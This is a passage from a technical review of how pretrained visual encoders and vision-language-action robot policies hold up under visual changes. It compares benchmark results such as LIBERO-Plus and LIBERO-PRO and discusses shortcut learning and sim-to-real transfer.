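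More recently, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) tested one frozen encoder with both kinds of algorithm in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*. They trained agents to find an object, such as a bed, in one of five simulated houses, then changed the materials of the walls, floors and ceilings, the lighting, the sky, the objects' appearance and the clutter. The floor plan, goal location and starting points stayed the same. The table gives success rates in the training house and after all the changes.

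| Encoder | PPO (model-free) | TD-MPC2 (model-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.94 → 0.29 | 0.99 → 0.51 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 0.92 → 0.66 | 0.99 → 0.83 |
| I-JEPA, frozen | 0.90 → 0.37 | – |
| Masked autoencoder, frozen | 0.92 → 0.25 | – |

DINOv2 helped both algorithms, so an agent that learns a model of the environment can still benefit from a pretrained encoder. Schneider and colleagues found otherwise, and Srivastava and colleagues list three possible but untested reasons: the visual factors in Schneider's experiments varied during training, the scenes looked less like indoor photographs, and the frozen features passed through a single linear layer.

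The linear layer is an unlikely cause, because Schneider and colleagues tried several layers with VC-1 and saw a negligible difference, and Jones and colleagues also used a single layer. Unfamiliar-looking scenes are not enough to explain the result either, because pretraining on photographs that look nothing like DMControl still helped PIE-G on video-hard. Variation during training remains the best-supported explanation. A decisive test would train the same agents with and without varied textures and compare the benefit of pretraining.

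### Which encoders stay robust

The masked autoencoder in the last table did no better than an encoder trained from scratch, so pretraining is not enough by itself. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) looked for properties that predict which encoders remain effective under visual shifts. They froze 15 encoders, trained policies on them by imitation in ten simulated manipulation tasks, and then changed the lighting and textures or added distracting objects.

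Encoders designed for robot control did well in training conditions, but the best of them ranked only seventh overall. The success rate of one fell from 40 per cent to 7 per cent. Two standard measures of a vision model, ImageNet accuracy and the tendency to classify by shape rather than texture, did not predict robustness among vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The tendency to classify by shape was a more promising predictor among convolutional networks.

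The best predictor for transformers was how well their attention picks out objects without training to do so. The researchers compared the area A that the last layer attends to with the area B that an object really covers, using the Jaccard index:

J = (area in both A and B) / (area in A or B).

If each region covers 60 pixels and they share 40, J is 40 / 80 = 0.5. Encoders with a higher index kept more of their success, even when the scene contained more distracting objects. This may be because a policy can more easily ignore the background when the features already separate it from the objects, but a correlation across existing models doesn't prove it.

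A test on a real robot also supported this, but only modestly, because each policy had just ten attempts. Under new lighting and positions, a policy that started from an encoder with a high index picked up a screwdriver four times, and one that started from a control-specific encoder never did.

Jones and colleagues found strong correlations between the Jaccard index and returns under their hardest shifts (0.80 in driving and 0.81 on the tabletop). But ImageNet accuracy correlated with returns even more strongly (0.92 and 0.86), contrary to what Burns and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Jones and colleagues included fine-tuned encoders. Fine-tuning lowers both the Jaccard index and ImageNet accuracy, so in their study each partly measures how much an encoder has forgotten. The study also included only two pretrained models, each in three versions.

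In their data, performance in training conditions correlated negatively with robustness (−0.22 and −0.50). A CortexBench score is therefore a poor predictor of robustness. Masked autoencoding produced the best average on CortexBench but some of the worst results in the altered houses. However, Schneider and colleagues found that VC-1, which was trained this way, was the only pretrained encoder to do well in both DMControl and ManiSkill2.

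### Lost detail and leftover nuisance detail

A frozen encoder's training may have discarded information the task needs. In PIE-G, for example, the agent scored 884 on walker walk in DMControl-GB's random-colour test with features from the encoder's second layer, but 306 with features from its fourth and final layer. Later layers encode what is in an image but lose the edges and outlines that show where the walker's legs are.

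How a policy uses the encoder's output matters for the same reason. A vision transformer produces a vector for each image patch and usually a summary vector for the whole image. Jones and colleagues used only the summary vector from CLIP, and their frozen CLIP agents drove worse than all the others, even in training conditions. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, had the same problem with a frozen DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Its summary vector was not precise enough for manipulation, so they trained a small attention layer to select information from the patch vectors.

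The opposite objection is that a frozen encoder keeps nuisance detail, which the head may learn to use. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, frozen DINOv2 protected agents from most changes of lighting, sky and objects, but changing only the wall, floor and ceiling materials still reduced PPO's success to 0.72. Each agent had trained in one house with one goal location, so it may have used a particular wallpaper to tell where it was, a shortcut that good features would make easier to learn. The experiment can't distinguish this from a general sensitivity to new materials.

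PPO with its own encoder had a different weakness, with success falling from 0.94 to 0.58 when only the goal object was swapped for another of the same type. This swap barely altered the image's overall colours. Agents with frozen encoders stayed at 0.82 or above, so pretraining helped them recognise a bed they had not seen before.

Encoders trained on video can be fragile too. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) reports how well a readout from frozen V-JEPA 2 features predicts actions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The score fell from 0.40 on clean images to −4.66 under the worst image disturbance, though the features may still have contained the information needed to predict the actions.

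Training an extra layer on top of an encoder can remove some of the visual detail that is irrelevant to control. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains such a layer to give similar features to situations with similar consequences for control, then uses those features for planning. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, changing the background did not reduce average success. When the whole encoder was trained from scratch, success fell by 29.4 per cent, so the added layer was not sufficient without pretrained features.

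DINOv3 was trained on far more images than its predecessor, 1.7 billion according to *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025). Experiments by Marangola and colleagues show that much still depends on how the policy is trained. They trained one policy directly by reinforcement learning on frozen DINOv3 features, and another, with the same encoder and architecture, to imitate a teacher that could see the simulator's underlying state. Both then controlled a real robot arm without further training.

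| Task | Direct, simulation | Direct, real robot | Imitation, simulation | Imitation, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 82% | 67% | 79% | 23% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 99% | 77% | 94% | 30% |

The two policies performed almost equally well in simulation, but the direct one succeeded more than twice as often on the real robot. Because both used the same frozen encoder, the difference must come from how the rest of the network learned. Unfreezing the encoder during imitation made transfer worse on both tasks. It is unclear how much of the difference is visual, since a real arm also differs from a simulated one in friction and motor response. Training also varied the textures, lighting and camera position and used about 27,000 photographs as backgrounds, so the direct policy's success can't be attributed to the encoder alone.

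## Robot manipulation benchmarks for vision-language-action models

A frozen encoder supplies only features, and each task still needs its own policy. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network pretrained on images and text, often from the web, and then trained to turn a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", into robot movements. OpenVLA, a widely studied example built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, divides the range of each movement component into 256 intervals and outputs the chosen intervals much as a language model outputs words.

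Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, which is also called supervised fine-tuning. Some then train with reinforcement learning, in which they attempt the task and receive a reward for success. Most evidence on visual shifts comes from models trained only by imitation, so, like most of CortexBench, it applies only indirectly to reinforcement-learning agents.

### Whether reinforcement learning improves visual robustness

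In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. In their simulated task, a robot arm puts an object on a plate. They first trained OpenVLA on 140 demonstrations to give it some ability at the task. They then trained one copy on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, beyond which more demonstrations brought no improvement. They trained another copy with PPO, giving it a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. During training, the scene varied among 16 tables, 16 objects and a range of positions.

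The visual tests used unseen tables or laid an unfamiliar texture over part or all of the image, with the texture cropped and resized differently at every step. The semantic tests changed the objects, the receptacles or the wording of the instruction, and the execution tests changed the positions of things in the scene. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, and the share of its training success that each model lost.

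| Test | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, share lost | Reinforcement, share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 | – | – |
| *Vision:* unseen table | 71.9 | 84.4 | 8 | 10 |
| Weak texture on objects and arm | 71.9 | 83.3 | 8 | 11 |
| Strong texture on objects and arm | 55.7 | 63.0 | 29 | 33 |
| Weak texture on whole image | 70.8 | 85.4 | 9 | 9 |
| Strong texture on whole image | 50.5 | 66.7 | 35 | 29 |
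| *Semantics:* unseen object | 45.3 | 71.4 | 42 | 24 |
| Unseen receptacle | 61.5 | 75.0 | 21 | 20 |
| New wording | 67.2 | 89.1 | 14 | 5 |
| Choice of two familiar objects | 61.5 | 75.0 | 21 | 20 |
| Choice of two unseen objects | 29.7 | 57.8 | 62 | 38 |
| Extra receptacle as a distraction | 67.2 | 81.2 | 14 | 13 |
| Choice of two unseen receptacles | 45.8 | 59.9 | 41 | 36 |
| *Execution:* unseen positions | 56.8 | 80.7 | 27 | 14 |
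| Unseen starting pose of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 | 57 | 15 |
| Object moves during the episode | 28.6 | 74.5 | 63 | 21 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning had the higher success rate in all five visual tests, but it also had the higher success rate in training. On average, each model's success rate fell by about 18 per cent from its training level, a drop of 17 percentage points for the reinforcement-learning model and 14 for the other. Reinforcement learning therefore made the model better at the task but no more robust to visual change.

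The results were very different in the execution tests, where the supervised model's success rate fell by about half on average and the reinforcement-learning model's by about a sixth. Liu and colleagues found that trial and error had taken the arm through a wider range of positions and hand angles than the demonstrations, which followed the planner's paths. Trial and error also taught the model to recover from failed grasps.

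The same account explains why visual robustness didn't improve. An agent that explores reaches new positions and makes new mistakes, but it can't create new textures, because the simulator sets those. Both models saw the same 16 tables. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither became robust to visual changes beyond the variety imposed in training, which fits the KAGE-Bench results on training backgrounds.

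The study covers one task in one simulator. Human demonstrations, which would include some recoveries from mistakes, might also narrow the difference in execution.

### LIBERO-Plus and its seven kinds of change

Many researchers report VLA results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten tasks each. By 2025, leading models succeeded in more than 95 per cent of episodes. But the test tasks are the training tasks with objects moved by barely visible amounts, so a high score is weak evidence of robustness.

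*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends LIBERO to 10,030 altered tasks. Four of its seven kinds of change are mainly visual: camera view, lighting, background textures and sensor noise such as blur. The other three affect the arm's starting pose, the instruction and the layout of objects. In 2025, OpenVLA and π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, performed poorly on the altered tasks.

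Two models from 2026 show how much models can differ in their weaknesses. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports scores for ABot-M0, and *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a model designed for fast control. The table compares them with the earlier models. All scores are success rates in per cent, and none of these models trained on the altered tasks.

| Model | Training | Original LIBERO | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | All seven kinds |
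|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Imitation | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| π0 | Imitation | 94.2 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitation | 97.1 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | Imitation | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 55.8 |
| RIPT-VLA | Imitation, then reinforcement | 97.5 | 55.2 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 73.5 | 68.4 |
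| ABot-M0 (2026) | Imitation | 96.8 | 65.7 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 80.0 |
| Leap-VLA (2026) | Imitation | – | 77.2 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 82.6 | 69.2 |

RIPT-VLA, the only model refined by reinforcement learning, scored slightly below OpenVLA-OFT on all four visual changes. Fei and colleagues didn't design this as a controlled comparison, but the result is consistent with those of Liu and colleagues.

Under new camera views, OpenVLA-OFT scored 56.4 per cent with a camera on the robot's wrist and 10.4 per cent without one. This is partly because LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera, so a model with a wrist camera can still rely on an unchanged view. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of episodes. When they blacked out both views, success fell almost to zero. LIBERO-Plus therefore has a baseline for a policy without sight, which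 many benchmarks lack.

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes. The pairs lowered performance more than expected from their separate effects, as the combined distractions did in DMControl.

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations that included the kinds of change LIBERO-Plus tests. Its score rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent overall and from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera view changed, but reached only 30.3 per cent when the arm started in a new pose. Because the model had trained on these kinds of change, its scores no longer measured how well it handled unfamiliar ones.

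### Scores in late 2026

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent score, 94.6 per cent, in *CogACT2*. Their model has only 2.4 billion parameters. They pretrained it on about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations, plus human video and still images converted into target movements. None of this data was tailored to the benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent for another imitation-trained model, 2.1 points above π0.5, the successor to π0. New camera views and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult for the ΔWAM model.

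The overall score is an imperfect measure of visual robustness because three of the seven kinds of change aren't mainly visual. *X-World* (2026) reports an overall score of 76.5 per cent for its model, compared with 69.6 for OpenVLA-OFT. But its model did worse than OpenVLA-OFT on camera views (by 3.8 points), backgrounds (7.5) and noise (16.1).

### Memorised layouts in LIBERO-PRO

A model can also be unaffected by a new background and still depend on objects being in their usual positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the objects' appearance and position, the instruction, the task and the surroundings. It evaluated OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all trained by imitation.

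The models often repeated a movement from training regardless of the scene. When told to pick up the salad dressing, a model reached for a can of alphabet soup that stood in the dressing's place. When the researchers removed the dressing, the model grasped at the empty spot. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. OpenVLA and π0 failed once an object had moved more than 0.2 units from its usual position, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4 units.

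Grasping at nothing is weaker evidence of a shortcut than failing to reach an object in plain sight, because no training episode had shown the model that it could decline. The object's position had predicted the right action throughout training, as the coin's had in CoinRun, so failing to reach a visible object suggests that the model relied on position, and not just that it tolerates new images poorly. Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern in several models, which were barely affected by extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target had moved.

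Further reinforcement learning on the original scenes did not stop π0.5 from repeating memorised movements. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) examines a version of the model trained further with PPO on LIBERO tasks. When objects swapped places or the instruction named a new target, its success rate stayed within 4 points of the imitation-trained original in every suite. PPO had rewarded success only in the familiar layouts, where the memorised movements already worked.

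Adding a planner that checks the result of each step and chooses the next one can improve a system's performance. In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter planner to direct a frozen VLA. They tested it on LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions and changed tasks.

| System | Success on LIBERO-PRO (%) | Success on LIBERO-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 50.0 | – |
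| With the original planner | 18.1 | 19.2 |
| Planner after imitation | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| Planner after imitation and reinforcement | 71.0 | 72.2 |

A planner based on GPT-5.5, with stored notes from earlier attempts, reached 72.1 per cent on LIBERO-PRO. A smaller planner had practised the same tasks from other starting positions, so its LIBERO-PRO score isn't zero-shot. The LIBERO-Plus changes were new to it, and reinforcement learning added 7.0 points under altered lighting. The VLA's own vision never changed, so the planner may simply have become better at choosing commands and responding to failures.

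These figures also can't be compared with every other LIBERO-PRO result. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the official procedure as averaging over four kinds of change, but the planner was tested on only the two where the 2025 models' performance had collapsed.

### What pretraining contributes

*How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (Chun, Jeong and Kim, 2026) examines what a model gains before it learns any robot task. The study uses networks built to generate or edit pictures and video. A world action model adapts such a network to predict how a scene will change and to choose the robot's actions. The models in this study learned by imitation.

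Chun and colleagues took images of the same simulator state with different lighting, background, noise or camera view, and measured how far the features moved. If h(x) is the network's feature vector for the clean image and h(x′) for the altered one, the displacement is d = h(x′) − h(x). They then calculated

orthogonality = 1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²,

where P keeps only the part of d that lies along directions in which clean scenes differ from one another. If d has length 5 and the part along those directions has length 3, the orthogonality is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. A high value means that a new background moves the features in ways that a new scene would not, so a policy can more easily tell the two apart. A low value resembles the earlier example in which a purple wall shifted the same feature that encoded the agent's position.

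They measured this before robot training, then trained the policies and tested them on LIBERO-Plus. Across nine starting networks, the correlation between average orthogonality and average success is about 0.91. The table compares three of these networks, with success in per cent.

| Starting network | Orthogonality | Camera | Background | Lighting | Noise | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
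| Wan2.2, pretrained on video | 0.594 | 16.4 | 53.7 | 78.2 | 37.7 | 46.5 |
| FLUX.2 with random weights | 0.724 | 65.3 | 56.8 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| FLUX.2, pretrained on image editing | 0.799 | 77.6 | 84.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 89.0 |

The two FLUX.2 rows give the clearest evidence because the models share a design and differ only in pretraining. Pretraining added 27 to 33 points on backgrounds, lighting and noise, but only 12 on camera views. Learning to edit images probably teaches a network more about changes in colour and lighting than about changes in viewpoint. Some of the gain could also come from being better at the tasks overall, which a comparison on clean scenes would show.

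The wrong kind of pretraining did not help. FLUX.2 with random weights beat the pretrained Wan2.2 by 17 points, so the network's design also matters. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is observational and does not isolate the effect of orthogonality.

Leap-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT have almost equal overall scores but different weaknesses. Leap-VLA scores about 21 points higher on camera views and 35 points lower on lighting. The *Leap-VLA* paper attributes this to the model's policy, which relies on geometry and motion but has overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training scenes.

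Repairing one weakness in a model can make it perform worse elsewhere. *Label-free Self-repair of Visual Fragility in World Action Models* (2026) describes a repair that raised one model's success on 289 altered backgrounds from 35.3 to 61.2 per cent, with no meaningful loss under noise or new starting poses. Other repairs with the same training budget helped less with backgrounds and lowered success by 7 to 25 points under several other kinds of change.

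### How varied data can still teach a shortcut

Large robot datasets contain many scenes, but the scenes may be correlated with the tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analysed Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Recordings from the same laboratory look much alike and differ clearly from those of other laboratories, so a camera angle can reveal which laboratory an image came from and therefore which tasks are likely. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on the collection instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that appeared only in another laboratory's data.

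For two equally large datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, Xing and colleagues derive

normalised dependence = 4 / (C + 4).

Here C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the dependence is 1, so viewpoint predicts task perfectly. If each has four viewpoints and four tasks, all equally common, C is 8 and the dependence is one third.

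The formula overstates how much a variety of viewpoints protects. If the datasets share no viewpoints, an image's viewpoint still identifies its dataset, however many viewpoints each dataset has. Adding viewpoints only makes that one bit of information a smaller share of the total. The cue becomes unreliable only when the datasets' viewpoints overlap.

Experiments support the importance of overlap between the viewpoints from which different objects are filmed. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 by imitation on a real robot arm, with one object always filmed from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When asked for the second object from viewpoint A, the model moved to the first, despite having been pretrained on a large collection of robot data. Adding demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints raised the success rate in these mismatched tests from 0.2 to 0.75, and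 the model stopped relying on viewpoint to choose the object. Generating artificial images from the missing viewpoints instead raised the success rate to 0.55.

In simulation, Xing and colleagues found that increasing the number of training viewpoints from two to ten made generalisation worse when each task had its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller model, fell to zero when viewpoints and tasks no longer matched. Large-scale pretraining can make a policy less sensitive to some changes of appearance, but it doesn't reliably remove shortcuts, because the fine-tuning data can still introduce a new false cue.

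### Whether simulated tests predict real robots

Nearly all the other results here come from simulators. Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, checked how well such tests match reality. Their benchmark varies 20 simulated tasks in 14 ways, including colour, texture, lighting, camera position and object size. They reproduced four of the tasks with 3D-printed objects and a real robot arm. They trained one copy of PerAct in the simulator and another on the real robot, then tested each in the setting where it was trained. PerAct is an imitation-learning policy that works with a three-dimensional grid of the scene.

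Success in simulation was moderately related to success in the real world, with an overall R² of 0.614 (a correlation of about 0.78). R² was highest for changes in table colour, at 0.94, and only 0.46 to 0.52 for changes in the handled object's colour, table texture and camera position. Changing the handled object's colour reduced real-world success by 82.6 per cent and was also among the most damaging changes in simulation.

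These figures don't show that each change has the same effect in both settings. For each kind of change, Pumacay and colleagues compared individual runs of the four tasks, so a high R² could arise because the same tasks are hard in both settings. They also had only two real-world versions of each altered factor.

The simulated changes made some tasks inherently harder. With every change applied at once, PerAct's average success rate over the 20 tasks fell from 34.5 to 6.4 per cent. Training on similarly altered scenes raised it to 27.5 per cent, so most of the drop came from unfamiliarity with the changes.

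Pumacay and colleagues trained a separate policy for each setting, so their results also don't show whether a policy trained in simulation will work on a real robot. Marangola and colleagues' policies performed almost equally in simulation but very differently on the real arm, which is a reason for caution.
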